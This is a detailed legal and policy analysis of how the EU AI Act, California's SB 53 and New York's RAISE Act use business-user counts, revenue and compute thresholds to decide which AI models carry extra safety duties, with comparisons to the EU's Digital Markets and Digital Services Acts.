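# User-Count and Revenue Thresholds in AI Laws as Measures of Exposure

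## What the thresholds are and what they are used for

Several AI laws use a measure of size to decide which models or developers have extra safety duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027.

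All three laws pair the size threshold with a test of how much computing went into training a model. Customer numbers and revenue describe a business, but the laws' duties concern harm from what a model does. This difference matters more with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own through software tools, because one customer may run a single agent or several thousand.

### Models, access and agents

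The EU law applies to general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large amounts of data, mostly without human labelling, can do many different tasks competently, and can be built into many products. The American laws use the term "foundation models" for nearly the same thing. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). The amended RAISE Act has the same definition (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York's governor signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The EU's compute threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

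A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let other companies' software send requests to it through an API (application programming interface). It can also publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone can download and run a copy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of API access and Meta's Llama 3.3 as an example of an open-weight model. A developer that offers an API has a record of accounts, requests and payments, but one that publishes weights may have little idea how many copies there are, because they run on other people's machines.

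An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human input, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. None of the three laws counts agents, but all of them refer to things agents do. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One listed cause is a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human supervision. Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act includes a model's autonomy and access to tools among the criteria the Commission must consider.

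### Exposure, capability and compute

Capability is what a model can do. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train it, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* treats compute as one of several approximations of capability. Exposure is how many people, organisations or systems a model's behaviour can affect, and how often. A model may have no users on the day of its release and a hundred million a year later, with no change in its training compute and perhaps none in its capability.

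Some harms depend mostly on exposure. A fault that appears once in a million uses will probably not appear within a year if the model is used a thousand times a day, but it will appear about a hundred times a day if the model is used a hundred million times a day. Other harms require only a single user, if the model is capable enough to help that user build a weapon.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined harms that depend on wide use in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their main example is bias. A chat assistant that leans slightly to one side of a political question has little effect in any one conversation, but across millions of them it may shift public opinion, even if the model is not advanced. They thought harms from reach were almost certainly happening already, but were likely to be less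 severe than harms from frontier capabilities because reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes.

That judgement rests on a narrow idea of reach. Röttger and colleagues counted the people who interact directly with a model and did not account for where the model is used, for example in hospitals or financial systems. This simplification is reasonable for a chat assistant but less so for an agent with access to a payment system, because the people affected may never have used the model.

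### Estimating harm and sparing small firms

A size threshold can serve as an estimate of how much harm is possible, or it can spare small firms the cost of compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives an example of each from outside AI. The Dodd-Frank Act places banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision because they are systemically important. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts small businesses, those with less than $500,000 in annual revenue, from its record-keeping requirements.

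The EU's threshold of 10,000 business users serves as an estimate of possible harm. The Commission uses it to judge a model's impact on the market, and none of the Annex XIII criteria concerns what a provider can afford. California's $500 million revenue threshold is mainly meant to spare small firms. The legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The statute also directs a state agency to review the definition of a large frontier developer every year so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists an amendment to the bill that confined the safety-framework duty to large frontier developers.

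The two figures should be judged by different standards. An estimate of harm works if models below the line could do little damage, while a relief for small firms works if firms below the line would struggle with the cost, even if a dangerous model goes through with lighter duties. California's legislators recognised this in another of their findings, that models from smaller companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. Newsom had made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that covered models costing at least $100 million to train. He warned in the veto message, quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. Evidence that revenue tracks exposure badly therefore counts against treating the $500 million figure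 as a measure of danger, but it does not show that the test fails at its stated purpose.

### Four kinds of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a threshold as a rule under which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report sorts the possible quantities for AI into properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, properties of the model itself, and the model's impact once people use it. It advises choosing the kind that fits the law's aim, then considering how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. Citing an earlier New York AI policy, it warns that a policy may fail through widespread "null compliance" if firms alone decide whether it applies to them.

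**Developer size**, such as head count or revenue, suits a law meant to shield start-ups, but the working group thought such general tests undesirable for AI. A small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look modest by head count. The same tests can also catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. SB 53, which became law three months after the report, includes a revenue test that applies only to developers of frontier models. It therefore avoids catching huge companies that are only experimenting with AI, but it can still miss a small organisation with a powerful model.

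**Cost** covers computing, money, data and energy. Compute is by far the most common choice because fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to verify it. It also has well-known weaknesses. Image, text and video models need very different amounts, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given capability requires. More of the computing now happens after training, when a model answers. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports similar criticism of SB 1047's fixed line, which critics feared would come to catch routine models while missing small, efficient ones. Compute also does not measure how widely a model is used. The working group concluded that compute should not be used alone and may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. The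 Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed in its comments on the draft that compute combined with other measures is preferable to a test of the developer.

**Properties of the model** include its score on a test, such as one for finding software vulnerabilities. Such scores relate most closely to the concern about misuse, and outsiders can repeat the test. But the results are available only after development, and experts do not yet agree on which evaluations are reliable enough to trigger legal duties.

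The EU's business-user threshold is an **impact** threshold. The model for such a test is the EU's Digital Services Act, which places heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An impact threshold fits a law about large-scale disruption better than the alternatives. Its main drawback is that nobody can count users before release, so a developer may learn that it is covered when it is too late to change how it handled the training data. Developers may also lack user numbers, especially for open-weight models. The working group suggested collecting these numbers from the companies that host models for download or run them for customers. It added that the kind of use matters as well as the amount, since a model that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit has more effect per use than one that drafts emails.

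SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The revenue threshold does fairly well on timing because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer knows whether it meets the threshold before it deploys anything new.

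### Covered by either test, or only by both

What a size figure can achieve depends on how the law combines it with compute.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The first is having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The second is a Commission decision that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account the Annex XIII criteria, which include the number of business users. A large user base can therefore lead to classification. Providers can argue against classification when they notify the Commission that a model has crossed the compute threshold, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*. But the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's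 *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains, so a provider cannot avoid classification by showing that the model has few users.

Under the EU AI Act, passing 10,000 business users leads to a systemic-risk classification only if the Commission designates the model after an overall assessment. Recital 111 describes systemic risk as arising from high-impact capabilities "or" from reach. This is in some tension with Article 3(65), which defines it as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the Commission may lawfully take reach into account, but it is less clear how far reach could justify designating a model with modest capabilities.

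California and New York impose their heavier duties only on a developer that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. CSIS describes California's SB 53 as covering only developers above the revenue threshold, which is true of the heavier duties but not of these.

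In the results table, "size" means the number of business users for the EU and group revenue for the two states. "High compute" means compute above each law's threshold.

| | Large size | Small size |
|---|---|---|
| **High compute** | Either (EU): covered. Both (California, New York): covered, with the heavier duties. | Either (EU): covered. Both (California, New York): lighter duties only. |
| **Low compute** | Either (EU): covered if the Commission designates the model. Both (California, New York): not covered. | Either (EU): not covered by these two tests, though the Commission may designate on other criteria. Both (California, New York): not covered. |

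Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the EU, the model is presumed to carry systemic risk from the start. In California, the start-up must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but does not need a safety framework. Now suppose another model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train and has 50,000 business customers in Europe. The Commission could designate it as a systemic-risk model, but neither state's law would apply to it, even if its developer earned billions.

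Measurement errors have different consequences under the two arrangements. If a count of business users understates a model's exposure, the EU may overlook a popular model below the compute line, but models above the line are still covered. If revenue understates exposure, a frontier developer in California or New York does not face the heavier duties. The EU also classifies each model separately, while the states classify the developer, so a large frontier developer's safety framework covers its least popular frontier model as well as its most popular one.

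Because their compute thresholds differ, the laws also classify some models differently. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU treats those fifteen as high-compute models, but California and New York do not treat them as frontier models, regardless of revenue.

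## The EU AI Act's test of 10,000 business users

The test of 10,000 business users matters mainly for general-purpose models below the EU's compute threshold, because the law already presumes that models above it pose systemic risk. The provider of a model below the threshold has the extra duties for systemic-risk models only if other evidence, such as benchmark results, shows that the model has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates the model. The number of business users counts only towards the Commission's decision.

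### How the Commission designates a model

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Article 52, in the current text on the AI Act Service Desk, refers to alerts under Article 90(1)(a), which concern a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The panel would therefore have to describe a specific danger, and having many business customers does not count as one. The Commission does not have to follow an alert.

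The Commission then considers the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five describe the model: its number of parameters, its training data, the computation used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on capability tests, which cover its autonomy and tools. The last two concern its users. Neither the annex nor recital 111 assigns weights to the criteria.

A provider has no duty to tell the Commission that its model has reached 10,000 business users. The duty to notify within two weeks applies only to models with high-impact capabilities, including those above the compute threshold. For other models, the Commission has to find out itself whether they have reached that number. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and its powers include requesting information and documents and obtaining access to models, according to Wilson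 Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Article 52 does not provide for a hearing before the Commission designates a model. The provider's right to be heard comes from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which entitles everyone to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual decision against them. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The provider can also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts.

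Once a model is designated, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

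### One criterion among seven

Criterion (f) in Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is whether a model has "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach". The Commission must presume such an impact once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" established in the EU. Criterion (g) is "the number of registered end-users", with no threshold.

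The presumption in criterion (f) is much weaker than the presumption based on compute, which is enough by itself to classify a model. Meeting criterion (f) establishes only that a model has a high impact on the market, and the Commission must still weigh that finding against the other criteria in the annex.

Suppose a text-only model has 12,000 business customers in the EU but has no access to tools and is well behind the best models on every benchmark. It meets criterion (f), but most of the other criteria count against designation, so the Commission could reasonably decide not to designate it. Now suppose a model has 400 business customers but can work for days without supervision and operate other companies' software. No presumption about reach applies to it, but the Commission could still designate it. The Commission notes in an FAQ on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

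Because criterion (g) sets no figure, a chat app with 30 million registered consumers in Europe and very few business customers does not trigger the presumption, but a supplier of document software with 10,000 small firms as customers does. This is odd, because the political and cultural biases that worried Röttger and colleagues would spread mainly through such a chat app.

### Whether reach alone can be enough

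The Act's wording is ambiguous about whether the Commission could designate a model of ordinary ability because many people use it.

The case for reach starts with the wording of Article 51(1)(b), which lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a). Annex XIII repeats the phrase, and the word "or" suggests that impact can take the place of capability. Recital 111 likewise gives "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as the alternative to high-impact capabilities. According to Recital 110, which Röttger and colleagues quote, systemic risk increases with both capabilities and reach. The structure of the article also supports this reading, because a model with high-impact capabilities already falls under point (a). If designation required the same capabilities, the words "or an impact" would add nothing.

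The case against treating reach alone as a source of systemic risk rests on the Act's definitions. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and Article 3(64) defines those capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 3(65), such a risk can significantly affect the EU market either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. On this reading, a popular model of ordinary ability may do harm without posing systemic risk in the Act's sense. Recital 111 is the passage most favourable to reach, but even its sentence about reach begins with the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The recital's support is weaker still because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override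 an article.

The word "equivalent" is also unclear, because point (a) mentions only capabilities and doesn't specify what a model's impact must be equivalent to. In its published questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission takes the comparison to be with the impact of the most advanced models. Those models have far more than 10,000 business users, so a model that only just reaches that figure would hardly have an equivalent impact.

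If each of these provisions is to have some effect, the Act must let wide use make up for a moderate shortfall in capability but not a large one. A model slightly behind the frontier that much of European industry relies on would then be a strong candidate for designation, while the provider of a weak model with 10,000 customers would have a good chance of overturning a designation in court. This reading will remain uncertain until a provider challenges a designation and the court interprets the text.

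Designating a model for its reach would help somewhat with harms from wide use, although the duties are mainly about risks from high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance. Its drafters had deliberately limited the four main categories of systemic risk to those specific to high-impact capabilities, and they listed risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination only as further ones to consider. Some commitments, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would do little about political bias. But most were general enough to apply, and a provider could report tests for bias in the same document as tests for dangerous capabilities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, also summarises the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their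 capabilities.

### Who counts as a registered business user

The Act does not define "registered business user", and each part of the phrase leaves room for very different counts.

"Made available" probably refers to access, not use. Article 3(10) defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A business that opened an account and never sent a request would then count. So would every customer of a cloud service that offers models from several developers, such as Amazon Bedrock. If such a service has 50,000 business accounts in Europe and adds a new model, that model is arguably available to 50,000 businesses on the first day, even if only 30 ever try it.

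The same reading affects new versions of a model, since companies often replace the model behind a product. Under this reading, an established provider that switches all its customers to a new model can pass 10,000 business users within minutes, whereas a count of actual use would start from zero with each model. The provider can also predict this before release, which removes much of the timing problem that California's working group saw in thresholds based on impact, though only for companies that already have many customers.

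The annex also doesn't say where a business must register to be counted. If a developer sells API access to one accounting-software company, and that company's 15,000 business clients in the EU all use the model, the developer's records show one business user, while a count that includes the clients shows 15,001. It is also unclear whether a company with 5,000 staff accounts is one user or 5,000, whether subsidiaries in six countries count separately, and whether a public hospital is a business. "Business user" most naturally means the organisation, in which case a bank that runs thousands of agents counts the same as a self-employed designer who asks for one logo a month.

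Open-weight models fit the phrase worst. Recital 97 of the Act lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market, so the law clearly covers downloadable models. But a business can often download one without opening an account with the developer, and it can pass copies on. On a strict reading, such a model may have no registered business users, however many companies run it. On a broad reading, a model on a public website is available to every business with an account there, so nearly every public model on a popular hosting site would pass the threshold. Under either reading, the count is a poor measure of how many businesses depend on the model.

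Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. One reason is that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can cover a model used in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the EU. A large company that developed such a model might use it to run agents throughout its business and still be the model's only business user. If the model were below the compute threshold, the Commission would have to rely on its capabilities instead of criterion (f).

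### The same figure in the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU competition law, also uses a figure of 10,000 business users, but quite differently from the AI Act. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies with platforms, such as app stores and online marketplaces, that other businesses need in order to reach customers.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act, Annex XIII(f) |
|---|---|---|
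| **Who counts** | Business users in the EU who were active during the year | Registered business users in the EU to whom the model is available |
| **Period** | The last financial year, with a further test over three years | None |
| **Method** | An annex with a rule for each type of platform | None |
| **Other figures that must be met** | 45 million monthly end users in the EU, and a minimum turnover or market value | None |
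| **Duty to report reaching the figure** | Yes, within two months | No |
| **Effect** | With the other tests, a presumption that the company is a gatekeeper, which it can contest | A presumption of high impact through reach, one of seven criteria |

The annex on method settles many of the questions that the AI Act leaves open. For an online marketplace, a business user is active if it listed an item or made a sale on the platform during the year, so an abandoned account drops out of the next year's figure. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, a model once available to 10,000 businesses has still "been made available" to them after they leave. A provider that loses most of its customers may ask for a reassessment on that ground, but the wording does not clearly remove the presumption.

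A count of 10,000 business users also means much less for AI models than for platforms. In the Digital Markets Act, a business user is someone who uses a platform to provide goods or services to end users. Ten thousand of them indicate that many traders depend on one company to reach the public, which is the problem the law addresses. A business with access to an AI model may depend on it completely, or may only use it to tidy up internal emails.

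The AI Act's drafters probably took the number from the earlier law, because both laws use the same figure and the same phrase about business users established in the EU. Neither Annex XIII nor recital 111 explains why 10,000 business users should indicate that an AI model has a high impact. If the drafters did borrow the figure, they left out the rules on activity, the counting method and the companion tests that made it selective.

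### How selective the figure is

For leading AI companies, 10,000 is a low number. Anthropic reported more than 300,000 business customers worldwide in September 2025, and OpenAI reported more than one million two months later. Anthropic would have passed the threshold if one in thirty of its customers was in the EU, and OpenAI if one in a hundred was. These totals cover all of a company's models, whereas Annex XIII applies to each model separately. But if everyone with access to a model counts as a user, a company that offers all its models to every customer reaches the threshold with almost every model, including minor ones.

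The threshold is also low relative to the size of the European economy. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a model can pass the threshold with about one in 3,000 of them. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and most of those are micro or small enterprises. If 10,000 business customers have five users each, the model reaches 50,000 people. With 100 users each, it reaches a million. Röttger and colleagues suggested treating reach as relevant to systemic risk only when it affects millions of people, so the Act's threshold will often be far below theirs.

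A threshold of 10,000 business users may still be fairly selective among all general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues expected a few models to serve many millions of people and many others to serve few. If so, the threshold would separate commercially successful models from obscure ones, but it would not single out the most widely used. It therefore suits a first filter, after which officials look at the evidence, but it is much too low to show whether a model's impact equals that of the most advanced models.

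### The position in December 2026

No designation based on reach is publicly known as of early December 2026. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should normally become public. Enforcement is also new. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from late July, describes a scientific panel of 60 experts that had only recently held its first meeting. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

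The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models cover who counts as a provider, what counts as placing a model on the market, and when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. They do not give a method for counting registered business users. In its questions and answers, the Commission had promised to clarify further how it would classify models with systemic risk, drawing on work by its Joint Research Centre. The study by Röttger and colleagues came out of that work, but it has no legal force and does not represent the Commission's position.

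The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the test. Its official text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and adds new prohibitions, but leaves Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. The Commission also keeps its power to amend the annex by delegated act, a type of secondary law that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission could therefore define "registered", switch to active users or raise the figure without a new law from Parliament and the member states.

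It has shown little sign of doing so. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave the criteria for systemic risk a low priority. Even the compute review has moved slowly. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the existing threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

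The two thresholds affect each other. While the compute threshold stays at 10^25 operations, it covers many of the most widely used models, and the Commission has little need to designate others because of their reach. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the fifteen or so models that CSIS counted between the two figures would lose the presumption. To keep the extra duties on those models, the Commission would have to show in some other way that each one had high-impact capabilities, or designate it under Annex XIII. Providers would then have good reason to dispute what "registered" and "made available" mean.

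## How the users of a model can be counted

The Commission has no official method for counting a model's users. The Joint Research Centre study by Röttger and colleagues, who belonged to a pool of 15 outside experts, proposes one, but it reflects their own view, not the Commission's. EU court rulings on how online platforms should count their users under the Digital Services Act give some idea of how the proposal would work in practice.

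### Whom the method counts

Röttger and colleagues chose this method because they were concerned about biases that spread through wide use. Besides political bias, their examples were a model that relies on gender stereotypes in creative writing, one that applies American norms to users everywhere, and one that misleads people about climate change. These harms come from ordinary use, so a provider cannot prevent them by looking for misuse.

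If biased chatbots do shift opinion, the effect on society depends on how many different people use them. Someone who sends a thousand messages a month still has only one vote, so it makes sense to count people, not messages. The study counts everyone who interacts directly with a model by giving it input and getting a response. This includes typing a question into a chatbot, uploading a contract for analysis, and calling the model from a program.

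The researchers do not count reading an article that a model wrote, seeing an AI-generated advertisement or losing an email to an AI spam filter. They left out this indirect exposure because including it would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model, and the figure could no longer distinguish one model from another.

Their basic measure is the number of users who send more than N requests to a particular model within a period T. They suggested a month for T but did not fix N. They thought N should be higher than one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. The choice of N could greatly affect the count for a model built into a search page or a phone, because many people use such a model only two or three times a month.

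What counts as a user depends on how people get to the model:

- Where an app or website requires registration, the host counts accounts, and one account usually means one person.
- Where it does not, the host counts internet (IP) addresses. This is less accurate, because one person may appear under several addresses.
- Where software sends the requests through an API, the host counts customer accounts.

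The researchers considered two other measures for APIs. They rejected API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, because one customer can create many keys and a key is not tied to a particular model. They rejected the number of requests because one customer may send many. Ignoring request volume makes sense when counting people, but an account that runs an agent day and night then counts the same as one that sends a few requests a week.

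### Why the hosts have to report

Under the proposal, every organisation that makes a model available to users would report its own user figures. The study calls these organisations "providers", but the AI Act uses that word mainly for a model's developer, so "host" is clearer. A host may be the developer, a cloud company, a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, or an employer that runs a model for its staff. Each month, it would send the authority a simple spreadsheet with a line for each general-purpose model and columns for registered users, unregistered users and API users. The authority would add up each model's figures across all hosts.

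Röttger and colleagues looked for ways to avoid this reporting and found none that worked. The authority could survey people about which AI products they use, but the AI Act regulates models, and most ChatGPT users do not know which model they are using, let alone which version. Because models gain and lose users quickly, the authority would also have to repeat the survey about once a month, with a large sample from across the EU.

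Public data such as downloads, likes on a model's page, search volumes and news coverage are easy to collect, but they measure popularity rather than use. A downloaded copy may never be used, or it may serve a million people. None of these figures shows when a model's use in the EU rises above a threshold or falls back below it. Closed models have no download counts, and a company could easily inflate its mentions on forums and social media.

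The researchers also considered how to exempt small hosts from reporting. They decided against using revenue or the number of employees, since a small company may serve many users. Instead, a host would have to report once its general-purpose models together had enough users, and keep reporting until it could show that its user count had fallen below the threshold. People who run a model only for themselves would never have to report.

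### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a developer offers a model in its own chat app and also lets a cloud company sell API access to it. One of the cloud company's customers, a reseller, has built a writing assistant on the model. The developer, the cloud company and the reseller each count the users in the EU who sent more than five requests in March.

| | Number |
|---|---|
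| Registered users of the developer's app | 2,000,000 |
| API accounts at the cloud company | 5,000 |
| Registered users of the reseller's writing assistant | 600,000 |
| **Total that the authority receives** | **2,605,000** |
| People who use both the app and the writing assistant | −150,000 |
| People with a cloud account who also use the app | −1,000 |
| The reseller's own cloud account | −1 |
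| **Different people** | **2,453,999** |

The reseller is a single account in the cloud company's records. If only the developer and the cloud company reported, the total would be 2,005,000, and the authority would miss most of the people who use the writing assistant. Röttger and colleagues acknowledged that API figures alone would understate a model's reach, sometimes by a lot, so they wanted the reseller to report as well.

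Once the reseller reports, the total is about 6% too high instead of too low. The authority cannot correct this because it receives only totals, which don't show who was counted twice. To identify the duplicates, the three companies would have to compare their customer lists, which would seriously intrude on privacy for a small gain in accuracy. The researchers expected double counting to have a negligible effect overall, and a 6% error would rarely matter unless the model was already close to the threshold.

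Small hosts may cause a larger error. The table treats each remaining cloud account as one person. Suppose instead that 900 of these accounts belong to small firms, each with a product that 500 other people use. If hosts with fewer than 2,000 users do not have to report, the total omits 450,000 people. The true number of users is then about 2.9 million, and the authority's figure is now 10% too low. The proposal assumes that a few hosts serve most users, which is plausible for chat apps. But a model that thousands of small software firms build into their products could have far more users than hosts report.

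### Open-weight models

This method works much better for open-weight models than counting the developer's customers. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and keeps no record of who downloads them. Six cloud companies offer the model through their APIs, forty start-ups build products on it, and a bank runs it on its own servers for 30,000 employees. The developer may have no users of its own to report, but the other organisations can all count theirs from accounts or logs, so the authority needs no information about the downloads.

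It does require knowing that all these hosts are running the same model. Companies often train an open-weight model further on their own data and give the result a new name. If each version counts as a separate model, a widely used family may never reach the threshold. If all versions count as one, the original developer may take on extra duties because of products it has never seen. The proposal does not resolve this, although another study in the same Joint Research Centre collection addresses when a modified model should count as a new one.

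Röttger and colleagues left open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand monthly figures from hosts. Article 91 lets the Commission request information from the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. A cloud company that only runs another company's model is not obviously a provider in that sense. The organisations that have the figures for open-weight models may therefore have no duty to hand them over, and the Commission might need new legislation to use the method fully.

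### Where the thresholds would lie

The proposal contains two thresholds. Röttger and colleagues expected the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users per host, so that hundreds of hosts would send in figures. They thought the second threshold, which marks when a model's reach becomes relevant to systemic risk, should be in the millions of users. They gave no exact numbers because very little is publicly known about how many people use each model, especially within the EU. Instead, they proposed starting the reporting several months before any duties depended on it and setting the thresholds once the data were in.

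The AI Act's 10,000 registered business users are organisations, not people, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But the researchers would ask a host to start submitting spreadsheets at roughly 10,000 users.

The two approaches can give very different results for the model in the worked example. About 2.5 million people use it, so it would probably count as a model with wide reach. If all 5,000 cloud accounts and 1,500 of the accounts on the developer's app belong to businesses, the model has 6,500 business users, fewer than the 10,000 needed to meet the Act's presumption. But if every business with access counts, and the cloud company has 60,000 business customers in Europe who could switch the model on, those customers alone are six times the threshold.

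### What a count of direct users leaves out

Leaving out indirect exposure keeps the count manageable, but it excludes some of the people a model affects most. Suppose forty employees at a bank use a model to help decide on 300,000 loan applications a year. The model's reach at this bank is 40, which doesn't include the applicants who would be harmed if the model were biased against people from certain districts.

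The researchers ignored where an organisation uses a model and assumed that the authority would not know what people asked the model to do. An hour of help with a medical diagnosis therefore counts the same as an hour of help with writing a poem.

### Forty-five million users under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, has for several years required online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU every six months. The Commission designates a service as "very large" if it has at least 45 million such users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The service must then assess the risks it creates for society, take steps to reduce them and submit to independent audits. It must also pay a yearly supervisory fee that depends partly on its number of users.

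The law does not say in detail how to count users. It allows the Commission to set a method in a delegated act, but the Commission had not done so by July 2026 and had issued only some guidance in 2023, according to Garot (2026), *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*. Companies therefore chose their own methods, and several went to court over the results.

#### Zalando

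The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own goods and lets other sellers offer theirs. Only the part with other sellers is an online platform under the Act. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users and designated Zalando as very large in April 2023. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted as users of the platform, a number it based on the value of the other sellers' sales.

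The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled against Zalando on 3 September 2025. Zalando often showed its own offer and those of other sellers on the same product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. Because the company could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information, the Commission was entitled to assume that all of them had, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025) explains.

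The ruling fits the Act's definition of an active user, which includes anyone exposed to information on the platform. People look at many things they do not buy, so a share of sales is a poor guide to how many people saw the other sellers' products. Garot notes that a company also cannot exclude people because they have no account, bought nothing, refused cookies or used the mobile app. It may exclude accidental visits, which services do by setting a minimum visit length, ranging from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando had chosen 10 seconds, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*.

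Companies should also leave out bots and avoid counting anyone twice, but only where they can do so without tracking people. Otherwise, according to Mason Hayes & Curran, they effectively have to overestimate. The court accepted this because designation depends only on whether a service is above or below 45 million users. Overestimating may bring a few extra services under supervision, but it reduces the risk of missing a very large one.

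An AI regulator could adopt the same principle. If a company's product uses five models and the company does not record which model answered which customer, the regulator could count all of the product's customers as users of each model until the company produced better records. This would give companies a good reason to keep logs and would require very little of the regulator. It would also inflate the user counts of models that hardly anyone uses, so it is safer in a law like the AI Act, where the Commission looks at other evidence before it designates a model.

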